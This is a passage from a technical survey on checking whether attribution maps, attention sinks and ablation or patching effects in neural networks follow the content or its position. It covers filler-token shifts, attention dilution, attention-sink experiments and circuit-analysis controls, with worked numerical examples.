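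Researchers can run a version of this test on real data if they can attach a stretch known to be uninformative. Ismail and colleagues did this with networks that identified which task a person was performing from brain scans. Networks trained only on the rest periods between tasks did no better than chance. The researchers then trained networks on a task period followed by a rest period. Of the 10% of features ranked highest in the LSTM's attribution map, more than 70% came from the rest period. Removing that top 10% lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the features ranked highest in a modified network's map lowered it by 6%. The LSTM therefore depended on activity that ranked low in its own map.

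### Two attempts to repair the maps

The modified network uses input-cell attention. At each step, an attention mechanism weights all the inputs so far and passes their weighted average to the LSTM, instead of passing only the current input. In symbols, Xₜ holds the inputs up to step t, and

Aₜ = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁Xₜᵀ)), Mₜ = AₜXₜ.

The LSTM receives Mₜ, averaged over its rows in these experiments. This connects the last step directly to every input, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain of memories. When Ismail and colleagues used this attention only in the last 10 steps, the map reached further back than the plain LSTM's but still faded, which supports their explanation for the fading.

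But this repair changes the model rather than the attribution method, so a good map of the new network doesn't show what the old one used. It can also limit what the network learns. When the box was in a different place in each sample, the input-cell version reached 77.6% accuracy, while the pooling and self-attention versions reached 100%.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, left the architecture alone and changed the training. At each training step, they compute the gradient for every input feature, replace the features with the smallest gradients by random values, and run the network again. The loss is

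L(f(x), y) + λ·KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)),

where L is the ordinary classification loss, x̃ is the altered input, and KL measures how far the two predicted distributions are apart. If the network depends on a feature with a small gradient, randomising that feature changes the output and raises the loss. Training therefore pushes the network to have larger gradients on the features it uses.

They repeated the early, middle and late test on an LSTM and measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of the highlighted cells that are informative, and recall is the share of the informative cells that the map highlights. Both are weighted by the map's values and combined over several cut-offs. With ordinary training, precision and recall were higher the later the informative features appeared. With saliency guided training, the LSTM's maps highlighted the informative features wherever they were.

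The same paper's results on ten other artificial datasets are less encouraging. The LSTM was right at least 99% of the time on all of them, so it had retained the signal. Yet the precision of its gradient maps was 0.113 below that of a random ranking with ordinary training and 0.119 below with guided training. Their recall rose from 0.017 below random to 0.019 above. Integrated gradients gained more from guided training, with precision rising from 0.083 below random to 0.024 below, and recall from 0.062 above random to 0.121 above. Guided training may even out a map across time steps without making it accurate.

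### Texts with no informative word

It is harder to control where the information lies in language, because position and content are correlated in ordinary text. Some words tend to open a sentence and others to close it. One solution is to remove the information altogether, as Kamp and colleagues did with their randomly labelled texts. Any preference for a position must then come from the network, the attribution method or the combination of the two.

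They built three datasets, each with 8,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. One mixed "table", "the" and full stops at random, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third put a fixed set of punctuation marks in random order. They trained each classifier ten times from different random seeds. Besides LIME, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, they tested gradient × input, integrated gradients × input, and Partition SHAP, which removes groups of tokens.

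If P gives the share of texts in which a method ranks each position highest and U is an even spread of 1/20 each, the position bias is the Jensen–Shannon distance between them:

JS(P, U) = √(½KL(P ‖ M) + ½KL(U ‖ M)), with M = (P + U)/2.

With base-2 logarithms, a method that always chose the first of 20 tokens would score 0.92. A method that chose it about three quarters of the time, and otherwise chose evenly, would score about 0.66, which is what the plain gradient scored on ModernBERT's full stops and commas.

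| Data | BERT, gradient | BERT, mean of six | ModernBERT, gradient | ModernBERT, mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Stops and commas | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Punctuation in random order | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The same method on the same model scored 0.66 on one dataset and 0.05 on another, although neither dataset had any informative tokens, so a single figure for "the position bias of gradients" would mean little. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on average, but its maps showed more bias toward particular tokens (0.29 against 0.19 on the punctuation data).

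To estimate how much bias each method adds, Kamp and colleagues measured how far its preferred positions were from those of the other five. In all six combinations of dataset and model, the method that disagreed most with the others was also the furthest from an even spread. This is weaker support for trusting the majority than it seems, because if five methods are close to an even spread, a sixth that is far from it will also be far from them.

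The networks also contribute to the preference for certain positions. Kamp and colleagues compared the ten trained copies of each classifier and found that their preferred positions differed more than random picks would. Averaging over the copies reduces the effect of these individual preferences, but not of any preference that all ten inherited from their shared pretrained weights.

A standard removal test couldn't detect the bias here either. Removing the top token, or everything except it, barely changed the predicted probabilities for any method, because the classifiers hadn't learned to use any particular token.

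### The same sentences in every order

Kamp and colleagues also tested real sentences, moving the content while keeping the label the same. They sampled sentences in sets of three, where either all or none stated a cause and effect, and trained the same two models to tell the two kinds of set apart. Every set appeared in all six orders, so each sentence came first, second and third equally often. If a map follows a particular causal sentence, the map's top token should fall in each of the three positions a third of the time.

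Both classifiers had F1 scores above 0.98, so they had learned the task. BERT's top tokens still fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal sentences. ModernBERT's top tokens were spread almost evenly in those texts, with distances of 0.01 to 0.03. In texts with causal sentences, ModernBERT's distance was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for Partition SHAP. A distance of 0.11 would result, for example, if one position received about 45% of the top tokens and the other two shared the rest.

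The maps may be accurate despite these deviations. Each causal text contains three sentences that could each justify the label, and a network may rely on the last one it reads. Removing one sentence at a time and comparing the drops in the class score would show whether BERT does this.

### A known motif in random DNA

Geneticists have used a similar design to test a model's output directly, without an attribution map. Their content is a motif, a short DNA pattern to which a regulatory protein binds. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, define the effect of a motif φ at position i as the average change in the output f when they insert it into N background sequences:

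I(φ, i) = (1/N) Σ [f(xₙ with φ at i) − f(xₙ)].

Averaging over varied backgrounds keeps the result from depending on what else one sequence contains. Koo and colleagues advise repeating the test with several kinds of background.

In *Modeling chromatin state from sequence across angiosperms using recurrent convolutional neural networks*, Wrightsman, Marand and colleagues (2022) applied the formula to networks that predict whether a 600-base stretch of plant DNA is open to regulatory proteins. They inserted each of 530 known motifs at every possible position, in both orientations, into 1,000 random sequences. For thale cress, a plant common in genetics research, the three most important motifs had the largest effect near the centre. The network may have learned this because the researchers centred each positive training example on the middle of an open region.

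The effect also rose and fell along the sequence in a sawtooth pattern. Wrightsman and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned that some proteins bind to one face of the DNA helix, or that the pattern could be an artefact of the max-pooling or LSTM layers. Measuring the distance between peaks would help distinguish these explanations, since the helix makes a full turn about every 10.5 bases, while a pooling artefact should repeat at the pooling width.

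Hammelman and Gifford (2021) ran a similar test in *Discovering differential genome sequence activity with interpretable and efficient deep learning* and found that position mattered much less. A motif had about the same effect at most positions in their 100-base inputs, but a different effect at the very start. Their network keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever in the sequence it occurs, which probably explains most of this stability.

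### Choices in running the test

The basic procedure is to build the data, check the accuracy and score the maps at every placement, and compare both with chance. The informative part should be the same size each time. In the 2019 LSTM test, the middle box was 40 steps long and the other two were 30, which made the middle signal easier to learn regardless of its position.

Three placements can reveal a trend, but they can't show whether a map gets worse gradually or fails only at an edge. Ismail and colleagues also moved the box through five placements in 2019, and the plain LSTM's maps still highlighted the box only when it was near the end. Inserting a motif into a trained network's input takes so little computing that every position can be tested. Testing them all is also safer, because averaging over the front third would hide an effect like the one Hammelman and Gifford saw at the first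 few bases.

Retraining the network for each placement gives it a chance to learn the signal wherever it lies, so the test shows whether a map can find a signal learned there. But this compares different networks and requires several training runs per placement. Without retraining, the test applies to one network, and the results include the effect of any position preference it learned from its data. A good default is to train one network on data in which the signal occurs at every position and then test each position separately. This works only if the network can learn such data. The plain LSTM couldn't, and its accuracy was 49.1% when the positions of the boxes varied.

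Frank, Widrich and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution assignment for deep-generative sequence models enables interpretability analysis using positive-only data*, placed amino-acid motifs at the front, middle or end of random sequences of 16 amino acids and trained a new LSTM on each dataset to predict the next amino acid. Their method, GAMA, missed a similar share of the motif positions in all three placements. This doesn't contradict the earlier LSTM results, because the sequences are short and GAMA sums integrated gradients over the predictions at every step, so no part of a motif is far from an output. GAMA also compares the result with the same network before training, which may cancel some of the positional pattern produced by the architecture.

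The chance level has to be calculated separately. For the Jensen–Shannon distance, it is above zero because a finite number of random picks never spreads perfectly evenly. With 20 positions, random picks give a distance of about 0.02 for 10,000 texts, 0.06 for 1,000 and nearly 0.2 for 100. A distance of 0.16 is clear evidence of bias in the pooled results of Kamp and colleagues, but it could easily arise by chance in a sample of 100 texts.

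Randomly guessing k motif positions out of 16 misses 1 − k/16 of them on average. Frank and colleagues used motifs of two to four amino acids, so random guessing would miss 75% to 88% of the positions. They give the random baseline as 93%, which is close to the value for a single guess at a single position. In their noisiest datasets, a method could miss fewer than 93% of the positions and still be no better than guessing.

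## Prepending neutral tokens to a language model's prompt

The signal in an artificial sequence can go anywhere, but rearranging the words of a real prompt usually changes its meaning. Researchers therefore usually keep a language model's prompt intact and shift all of it to later positions by prepending neutral tokens with no relevant content. This filler is like the plain canvas around a shifted photo, and it has the same weakness, because the model processes the filler too.

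### Inserting the filler

Many models start every input with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Later tokens tend to give BOS a large share of their attention whatever the text is about, a pattern called an attention sink. The filler should go after BOS, because some models depend on BOS being first. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained small models with BOS always first and then ran them without it. The average loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 7% to 0.05%.

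Removing BOS does less harm to widely used models. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), removing it raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B only from 2.66 to 2.79 and slightly lowered that of Mistral-7B, from 2.44 to 2.39. Still, leaving BOS in place has no downside and rules out one explanation for any difference.

In the prompt "The capital of France is", with one token per word and BOS at position 0, "France" is at position 4 and "is" at 5. Inserting eight filler tokens after BOS moves "France" to 12 and "is" to 13. In general, inserting m filler tokens there moves each original token after BOS from position i to i + m. The researcher then repeats the measurement at the new positions. If "France" originally had the highest attribution score, the highest score will now be at position 12 if attribution follows content, or still at position 4, now a filler token,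 if it follows position.

The moved and stayed scores also work here. The moved score compares positions 1 to 5 of the first map with positions 9 to 13 of the second, and the stayed score compares positions 1 to 5 in both maps. Both scores should leave out BOS, which doesn't move and often has the highest value in the map. Ablations and patches need the same mapping from position i to i + m.

Adding the filler as text and tokenising everything again can spoil the comparison, because the first word of the prompt may be tokenised differently or merge with the end of the filler. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "The" at the start of a text and "The" after a space are different tokens with different vectors. It's safer to tokenise the prompt once, insert the filler's token IDs into the resulting list, and check that the rest of the list is unchanged.

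The value of m must be a count of tokens, not words or characters. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used dots, letters and numbers as filler, and noted that a number in their counting sequence could take two tokens while a dot took one. A chat model's prompt also contains fixed markers that show whose turn it is. Placing the filler at the start of the user's message keeps these markers valid and moves only the tokens after it.

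One value of m isn't enough, because in models with rotary encoding, absolute position affects attention mostly within the first 25 tokens or so. Moving a word from position 4 to 12 may therefore matter much more than moving it from 60 to 68. Testing values such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 shows how the effect changes as m increases. Comparing 32 with 64 filler tokens tests the effect of position away from the start of the text, with filler present in both versions.

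### Pads, position numbers and filler text

Filler text changes the prompt's position numbers and gives the model more tokens to attend to. Other methods change only one of these. Pads are dummy tokens that software adds to make prompts in a batch equally long. A mask normally stops the real tokens from attending to them, but a researcher can leave them visible. Another method gives the existing tokens higher position numbers without adding any new ones.

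The expected result depends on the position encoding. With learned absolute positions, as in GPT-2, the model adds a vector p(i) to the embedding of the token at position i, so prepending tokens changes the input vector of every token after them. With rotary encoding, position affects the attention score between tokens at positions i and j only through the distance i − j, which prepending doesn't change for the original tokens.

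| Change to the prompt | Learned absolute positions | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Masked pads in front | New vectors, but only if the numbering counts the pads | No change |
| All position numbers raised by m | New vectors for every token | No change |
| All position numbers except that of BOS raised by m | New vectors for the prompt | The prompt is further from BOS |
| Visible pads or filler text after BOS | New vectors and more tokens to attend to | The prompt is further from BOS, and there are more tokens to attend to |

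*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) studies text classifiers whose answers depend on how the software batches their inputs. If the software numbers only the real tokens, from 0 to L − 1, masked pads don't change the numbering. If it numbers every column of the batch, adding s pads in front changes a real token's first-layer vector from e(xᵢ) + p(i) to e(xᵢ) + p(i + s). The mask doesn't prevent this, because the changed vectors belong to real tokens. In models whose positional terms depend only on distance, the predicted label didn't change in any of the 29,463 comparisons per model.

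The mathematics predicts the same result, so masked pads in a rotary model test the software rather than the effect of position. A difference larger than rounding error suggests a mistake in the mask or the position numbering.

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) tested the case in the second row by raising every token's position number by up to 10 in three short prompts, including "The capital of France is". The shift had a negligible effect on the predicted next token in six rotary models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral. GPT-2's probabilities were less stable, but its top prediction stayed the same for moderate shifts.

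The rotary result was guaranteed, since (i + 10) − (j + 10) = i − j. It doesn't show that these models ignore position, because adding 10 to every position number affects neither of the leaks that Ruscio and colleagues traced. The GPT-2 result is more informative because the shift changed the model's input, but the test used only three sentences and looked only at outputs.

Marro and colleagues also placed neighbouring tokens more than one position apart, which changed the outputs considerably. Their method also gives stretched tokens more weight in attention, but this factor cancels out when all tokens share it, so the larger distances probably caused the change.

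Filler after BOS increases the distance between BOS and the prompt. The control in the third row of the table isolates this change by leaving a gap in the position numbers where the filler would go. The researcher can run the prompt with no filler or gap, with a gap of m positions, and with m filler tokens. The difference between the first two runs shows the effect of the new position numbers, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of the filler tokens.

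### Attention dilution

Extra tokens take attention away from the rest even if the model has no interest in them. Suppose the last token of a prompt attends to twelve tokens. One of them, the key token, has a raw attention score (a logit) of 3, and the other eleven have 0. The key token's weight is

e³ / (e³ + 11) = 20.1 / 31.1 = 0.65.

Now add eight filler tokens with logits of 0:

20.1 / 39.1 = 0.51.

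The weight has fallen by a fifth, although no logit changed and the calculation doesn't depend on the key token's position. Putting the filler after the key token instead of before it would give the same result. A researcher who saw only the two weights might conclude that the head responds less to the key token at later positions.

If the filler receives a total share a of the attention, every other attention weight is multiplied by 1 − a, so dividing by 1 − a corrects for it. Here a is 8/39.1, or 0.20, and dividing 0.51 by 0.80 roughly recovers the original 0.65. If the corrected weight still differs from the original, the logits have changed. The correction doesn't undo the filler's effect on later layers, because the head has already passed on a weaker signal from the key token, mixed with whatever the filler's vectors contain.

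The size of the effect depends on the number of filler tokens and their logits. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) proves this in a lemma for pads represented by a vector of zeros, which have an influence only by adding to the softmax denominator. Even filler with low logits can have a substantial effect if there is enough of it. Eight tokens with logits of −3 would lower the key token's weight only from 0.65 to 0.64, but 128 of them would lower it to 0.54.

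A strong attention sink reduces the dilution. If a BOS token with a logit of 5 precedes the twelve tokens, the key token starts with a weight of only 0.112, and the eight filler tokens with logits of 0 lower it to 0.107. The drop is 4% instead of 20% because most of the attention was already on BOS. The same filler can therefore dilute attention much more in one head than in another.

Dilution is still partly tied to position, because the last token now attends to twenty tokens instead of twelve, and that count is one of the ways absolute position leaks into a rotary model. The example does rule out an effect of the key token's place among the other tokens.

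A researcher can remove the confound by keeping the total amount of filler fixed and moving the content within it. The content must be separate from the end of the prompt. For example, the prompt can contain a sentence that gives a locker code and end with a question about the code. The researcher can then put all eight filler tokens before the sentence, four on each side, or all eight after it. With equal logits, the key token's weight is 0.51 in every case.

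But this changes the key token's distance to the final token. If the larger distance lowered the key token's logit from 3 to 2.5, its weight would fall to 0.39, which would look like an effect of absolute position. The design also equalises dilution only for the final token, because the words of the sentence attend to all eight filler tokens when these come first and to none when they come last.

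A model may also use filler after the content to compute its answer. Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3, a large open model, solved 31% of small systems of equations without filler and 61% with filler between the question and the answer. Values computed at the filler positions affected its answers. Filler before the question gave no such benefit, which makes sense because the computation at each token can't use later tokens.

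Both designs are therefore worth running. Adding filler in front changes the amount of filler but not the content's distance to the end of the prompt, while moving the content within a fixed amount of filler changes that distance. An effect that appears only with filler in front is probably due to dilution or a response to the filler. One that appears only in the fixed-amount design is more likely to come from distance or from computation at the filler positions after the content.

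### Attention sinks can follow a token or a position

An attention sink is a good test case because the model could plausibly be attending either to the BOS token itself or to whatever token is at position 0. The topic of the text seems to have little to do with it. Ruscio and colleagues tried to predict which of four topics a text was about from the activations at single positions. They did no better than chance at the positions that received the most attention, and the positions where prediction worked best received less than 1% of the attention.

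One explanation for sinks is that they let an attention head do almost nothing. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head must assign attention even when the pattern it detects is absent. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to BOS, whose value vector (the information a token passes on when others attend to it) is very small in this head, so the head adds little to the result. A bright first token in an attention map may therefore mean that the head is inactive.

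Inserting filler after BOS can't show whether an attention sink depends on the BOS token or on position 0, since BOS stays at position 0. The researcher has to move BOS itself. When Ruscio and colleagues moved it to position 8, the sink moved with it. The strongest head's average attention to position 8 was 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B. They conclude that sinks are attached to tokens.

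That conclusion is too simple for Llama. When BOS was at position 8, the head that attended most to position 0 still gave the ordinary token there 0.59 of its attention. In Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no BOS token, the sink formed at position 0 with a value of 1.00. In the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained without a BOS token, the first token of the text also received more than 30% of the attention on average in about 65% of heads.

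Peng and colleagues explain how a sink can form at position 0 without any special token. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single unmixed vector. Later tokens average several vectors, which partly cancel out. In their simplified model, all the vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity α with a common direction, but otherwise point in random directions. If the attention weights are pᵢ, the expected squared length of the average is

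α² + (1 − α²) Σ pᵢ².

For the first token, the sum and the result are both 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten others, the sum is 0.1, and with α² = 0.5 the result is 0.55. In Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, the measured length in the first layer fell from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.59 at position 64. Within two layers, the network amplifies this difference into a very large vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text, and later heads can use this vector as a sink.

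Peng and colleagues also found that removing BOS affected models very differently. In Mistral, the share of heads that gave the first position more than 30% of their attention fell from 87% to 2%, so the sink depended almost entirely on that token. In Llama-3.2-1B, the share fell only from 90% to 79%, and nearly all of the loss was in the first two layers. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to training, describing Mistral as using a sliding attention window, which would often exclude BOS.

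This is hard to reconcile with another result from Ruscio and colleagues, who replaced BOS in the same Llama model with a random uncommon token and found attention of less than 0.05 at position 0. They don't give the layer for that figure, but the results are compatible if it comes from one of the first two layers. If not, the 0.59 from their test with BOS at position 8 is also hard to explain, and it fits the account of Peng and colleagues better.

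Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, ran a cleaner version of the test. They replaced one token of a text with an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a document, at the start or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Replacing a token instead of adding one kept the text the same length and avoided extra dilution. They compared a standard model with a matched one that has a learned gate, which can turn down the output of each attention head. The table shows how often the end-of-sequence token was the strongest sink. The first row is for text without that token and shows how often position 0 was the strongest sink.

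| Place of the end-of-sequence token | Standard model | Gated model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Start | 93.0% | 70.6% |
| One quarter | 87.8% | 75.3% |
| Half | 91.1% | 88.5% |
| Three quarters | 95.3% | 99.0% |

Fewer tokens can attend to a late token, so Kim and colleagues divided the attention each position received by the number of tokens able to attend to it. They also left out positions near the end of the text. In the standard model, position 0 was the strongest sink more often than not when no special token competed with it, but a special token became the strongest sink almost wherever it appeared. Kim and colleagues conclude that both a token's position and its identity matter.

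An attention map and a gradient-based map of the same run could also give different results about whether an effect has moved. When the end-of-sequence token came later in the text, position 0 was no longer the main attention sink in the standard model, but the gradient of the loss with respect to position 0's value vector was still 24 to 29 times as large as the average for other positions.

### Choosing a filler

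Padding tokens may not be neutral filler, even though they are meant to carry no meaning. Models are normally trained with these tokens masked, so they are not trained to ignore unmasked ones. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, put up to 128 unmasked padding tokens in front of prompts for ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They compared activations with and without the padding on 128 prompts, and scored the answers to another 128 prompts against reference answers.

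The activations changed most in the two Llama 2 models and two of the smallest Qwen models. In both Llama 2 models and Qwen-1.8B, answer quality dropped sharply from four pads onwards. When asked whether it was human, the smaller Llama 2 model gave a sensible answer with four pads, an empty one with eight and a string of fragments with sixteen. The Llama 3 models' answers deteriorated less, and the Gemma models' answers did not get worse with any amount of padding and sometimes improved.

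Some of the damage may have come from moving the BOS token. Himelstein and colleagues describe putting the pads before the whole prompt, which would push BOS away from position 0 in a model that uses it. Whatever the cause, if a model has stopped producing sentences, its attribution map is not evidence about position.

Repeating BOS isn't neutral either. Peng and colleagues put between one and eight copies of it before short texts and measured the loss on the texts themselves. In Llama-3.2-1B, the loss rose from 3.22 with one copy to 3.92 with eight, which halves the typical probability of the correct next token. In a second condition without BOS, they repeated the first ordinary token of the text instead. Seven extra copies still raised the loss, though by less, from 3.32 to 3.66.

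Kim and colleagues' test shows that end-of-sequence tokens form a sink of their own, and punctuation can too. In two gated models, they found that 43% to 45% of the natural sinks other than the first token were separators such as full stops, commas and line breaks. A row of dots may therefore give the model new sinks as well as moving the prompt. A random sequence could disturb the model in a different way. On a simple addition task, Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled numbers and letters helped about ten percentage points less than dots or ordinary counting, although their filler came after the question rather than before it.

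That leaves ordinary prose, which is closest to the model's training data but has content that could matter. For a question about the capital of France, a passage about a holiday in Spain would be a bad choice because it mentions another country. A few plain sentences on an unrelated topic are better, followed by a line break to separate them from the prompt. No passage is certain to be neutral, so the test needs several, ideally along with a different kind of filler, such as a counting sequence.

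In models without BOS, whatever token comes first becomes the sink, and Ruscio and colleagues found heads in Qwen whose output later in the text varied with the identity of that token. Adding filler at the front would therefore change the sink as well as the position of the prompt. Starting both the original and the shifted version with the same token, such as a line break, and inserting the filler after it avoids this problem.

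Fillers of equal length shift the prompt by the same amount, so a difference between their results can't come from position. Suppose sixteen tokens from a weather report lower the attribution score of "France" by 30%, while equally long fillers made from a recipe and from counting each lower it by about 5%. Most of the 30% drop then comes from the weather report's content. The 5% drop could still come from position or dilution, and skipping sixteen position numbers without adding any tokens would help to tell which.

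## Checking that ablation and patching effects move with the content

Shifting the content can also check a causal experiment, such as ablation or activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The intervention does change the output, but the effect may depend on the position where the researcher intervened rather than on the content there.

The replacement value can cause this. A component's average output at token 5 may disturb the model when inserted at another position, simply because the value is unusual there. It can also happen because a component's role depends on the position rather than on the token there. For example, ablating the first token's activations disrupts every head that uses that token as an attention sink, whatever the text.

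### The effect at the old place and at the new one

The control measures the effect at both the content's old position and its new one after the shift. In an invented example, ablating one component at token 5 lowers the logit difference between the correct answer and its rival by 2.0. The researcher then inserts eight filler tokens after BOS, which moves the content to token 13, and ablates the component at token 5 and token 13 separately. The table shows three possible results.

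| Ablated token | Before the shift | After: follows content | After: stays in place | After: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| 13 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

If the effect is −1.9 at token 13 and −0.1 at token 5, nearly all of it has moved with the content. If the numbers are reversed, the component matters at token 5 even when that token is filler.

A mixed result is harder to interpret. The component may respond both to the content and to whatever token comes fifth. Or the average may combine two kinds of prompt. If the effect stays at token 5 in 40% of prompts and moves with the content in the other 60%, the averages are −0.8 at token 5 and −1.2 at the new position, although no single prompt gives a mixed result. Looking at each prompt separately can show whether this is happening. The filler token at position 5 may also contribute to the effect, in which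 case a different filler should change the −0.8.

Ablating both places at once tests whether their contributions add up. If the joint effect is about −2.0, they do. If it is −3.0, each place can partly compensate for the loss of the other, and the single ablations understate both contributions.

The filler can also change the answer's lead before any ablation, for example by diluting attention. If the lead is 4.0 before the shift and 3.0 after it, an effect of −2.0 before the shift removes 50% of the lead, and an effect of −1.9 after it removes 63%. Reporting both the raw effect and the share of the lead removed avoids confusion.

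An old-place effect of zero can result from how the prompts are built. If every prompt starts with BOS and the same eight filler tokens, the causal mask makes the component's output at token 5 the same in every prompt. The average over those prompts equals that output, so the ablation replaces the output with itself and the effect is exactly zero, however much the model depends on that position. Patching within a prefix that two prompts share has no effect for the same reason.

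Giving each prompt a different filler of the same length avoids this. With patching, the researcher can also copy the activation at position 5 in the original run into position 5 in the shifted run. If later layers use the activation at that position regardless of which token is there, the output should change.

### Scores added up over positions

The control requires a separate score for each position. Many automatic methods don't provide one, because they search for a circuit (a small set of components and connections that carries out a task) by adding up each connection's scores over all tokens. In the invented example, the sum is about −2.0 before and after the shift, whether or not the effect moves with the content.

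*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) found that adding up scores across tokens also distorts the circuit. Positive and negative scores at different tokens cancel out, and a connection with small effects at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token. The paper measured both errors in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Cancellation changed 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when different samples of prompts were scored with the same rule. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

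Their own method scores each connection at each position, including the connections through which attention passes information between tokens. They tried it on prompts that give the year a war began and ask for the last two digits of the year it ended. Its circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than position-blind ones and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. But every prompt in that dataset has the same number of tokens, so the starting year is always at the same position. The result shows that different connections matter at different positions, but not whether a position matters because of where it is in the prompt or because of the word there.

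For prompts of varying length, Haklay and colleagues divide the text into spans with labels such as "subject" and add up the scores within each span. They found that a language model can do the labelling about as well as people. A span keeps its label when it moves, which makes it easy to compare an original prompt with a shifted one. The filler needs its own span, and the scores at the old position within that span give the old-place effect. But the spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so the method can't directly compare prompts with reordered content.

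### Averages for each position

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts. This removes what is specific to one prompt and keeps what the prompts have in common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a separate average for each component c and position i:

ā(c, i) = mean output of c at position i, over all inputs with at least i tokens.

Separate averages for each position preserve the part of the activation normal for that position, but they no longer match once the content moves. In another invented example, a component outputs a single number, the sum of a content part and a position part. The position part is 1 at token 5 and 3 at token 13. The word at token 5 has a content part of 6 in this prompt and 2 on average, so the output is 7 and its average is 3. Ablation replaces 7 with 3, a change of −4.

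After a shift of eight, the same word gives 6 + 3 = 9. The average recomputed over shifted prompts is 2 + 3 = 5, so ablation again changes the output by −4. If the researcher uses the word's old average of 3, the change is −6. If the researcher uses the old average for token 13, where different words stood before the shift, it could be 8, and the change would be only −1. The effect would seem to grow or shrink only because of the replacement value.

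A prefix can also push tokens beyond the end of the table of averages. For positions past the longest input, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the average over all positions. If the longest input has 15 tokens, adding eight filler tokens to the front of a 15-token prompt pushes its last eight tokens outside the table. These include the final token, where the model makes its prediction, so that token's replacement would become an average over tokens of every kind.

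Some studies align the averages by other means. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) counts positions back from the final token because its prompts differ in length. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) exempts tokens from ablation according to their role, such as the label of a box. Both methods find the right token after a prefix is added. But the stored averages would still come from unshifted prompts, so the replacement in the example would be 3 instead of 5. Recomputing the averages takes one more pass over the shifted prompts.

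Other statistics can vary between positions as well. In Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, the model Llama-3.1-8B had one activation dimension that held 32% of the variance at tokens of the user's request. This could have distorted measurements of how the model decides to refuse a request. But those measurements used a control token at the end of the prompt, so Reblitz-Richardson checked the activations there. One check was the effective number of dimensions,

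PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the main directions of the activations. Ten directions with equal variance give 10, and one dominant direction gives about 1. At the request tokens, PR was 1.5, and rescaling the dimensions to equal variance raised it to 89. At the control token it was 10.3, and rescaling raised it only to 14.2, so the outlier had little influence there.

In another sample from the same model, PR at the request tokens was between 26.7 and 97.3 without rescaling, so the outlier may come from particular tokens rather than the request as a whole. Either way, an average over all positions could carry the outlier into a token that normally lacks it. After a shift, researchers should repeat the check at the token where they intervene.

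### Patching between runs of different lengths

When one run has a prefix and the other doesn't, the researcher has to decide which positions correspond. Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, had to do this for learned prefixes, short sequences of vectors trained to change a model's answers. Models that had judged syllogisms correctly called many valid arguments invalid, or contradictory statements consistent, once the prefixes were added. To find where this change could be undone, Chen copied activations from the run without the prefix into the run with it, from token i to token i + m for a prefix of length m, since a patch from i to i would put one word's activation on a different word.

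Let M be the wrong answer's score minus the right answer's score. The share of the change that a patch removes is

R = (M with prefix − M after patch) / (M with prefix − M without prefix).

These are the results for the latest layer that Chen tested before the final one:

| Model | All prompt tokens | Answer token only | Syllogism tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 MoE | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
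| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The zeros for the syllogism are weak evidence that its tokens were unimportant, because by such a late layer the model may already have moved the information it needs from them to later tokens. The patch on all prompt tokens also covers the instructions, the meanings of the answer options and the cue for the answer. Chen didn't patch these regions separately, so it isn't clear which of them accounts for the high values.

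The copied activations also come from a run in which every token was m places earlier, so the patch undoes the shift along with the prefix's other effects. The shift alone probably didn't change the answers. On Gemma, random prefixes of the same length flipped fewer than 1% of the valid judgments when the wording or the prompt changed, while learned prefixes flipped 54% to 56%. A stricter patch would copy from a run with a random prefix of length m, so that each token has the same position in both runs.

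### A grammatical circuit under six changes

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested a complete circuit on shifted sentences. The circuit matches a verb to its subject in Pythia-1b, a small open language model. For example, after "The guard near the doctors", the verb should be "is", not "are". The circuit has ten neurons at the subject, and one attention head and eight neurons at the last token before the verb.

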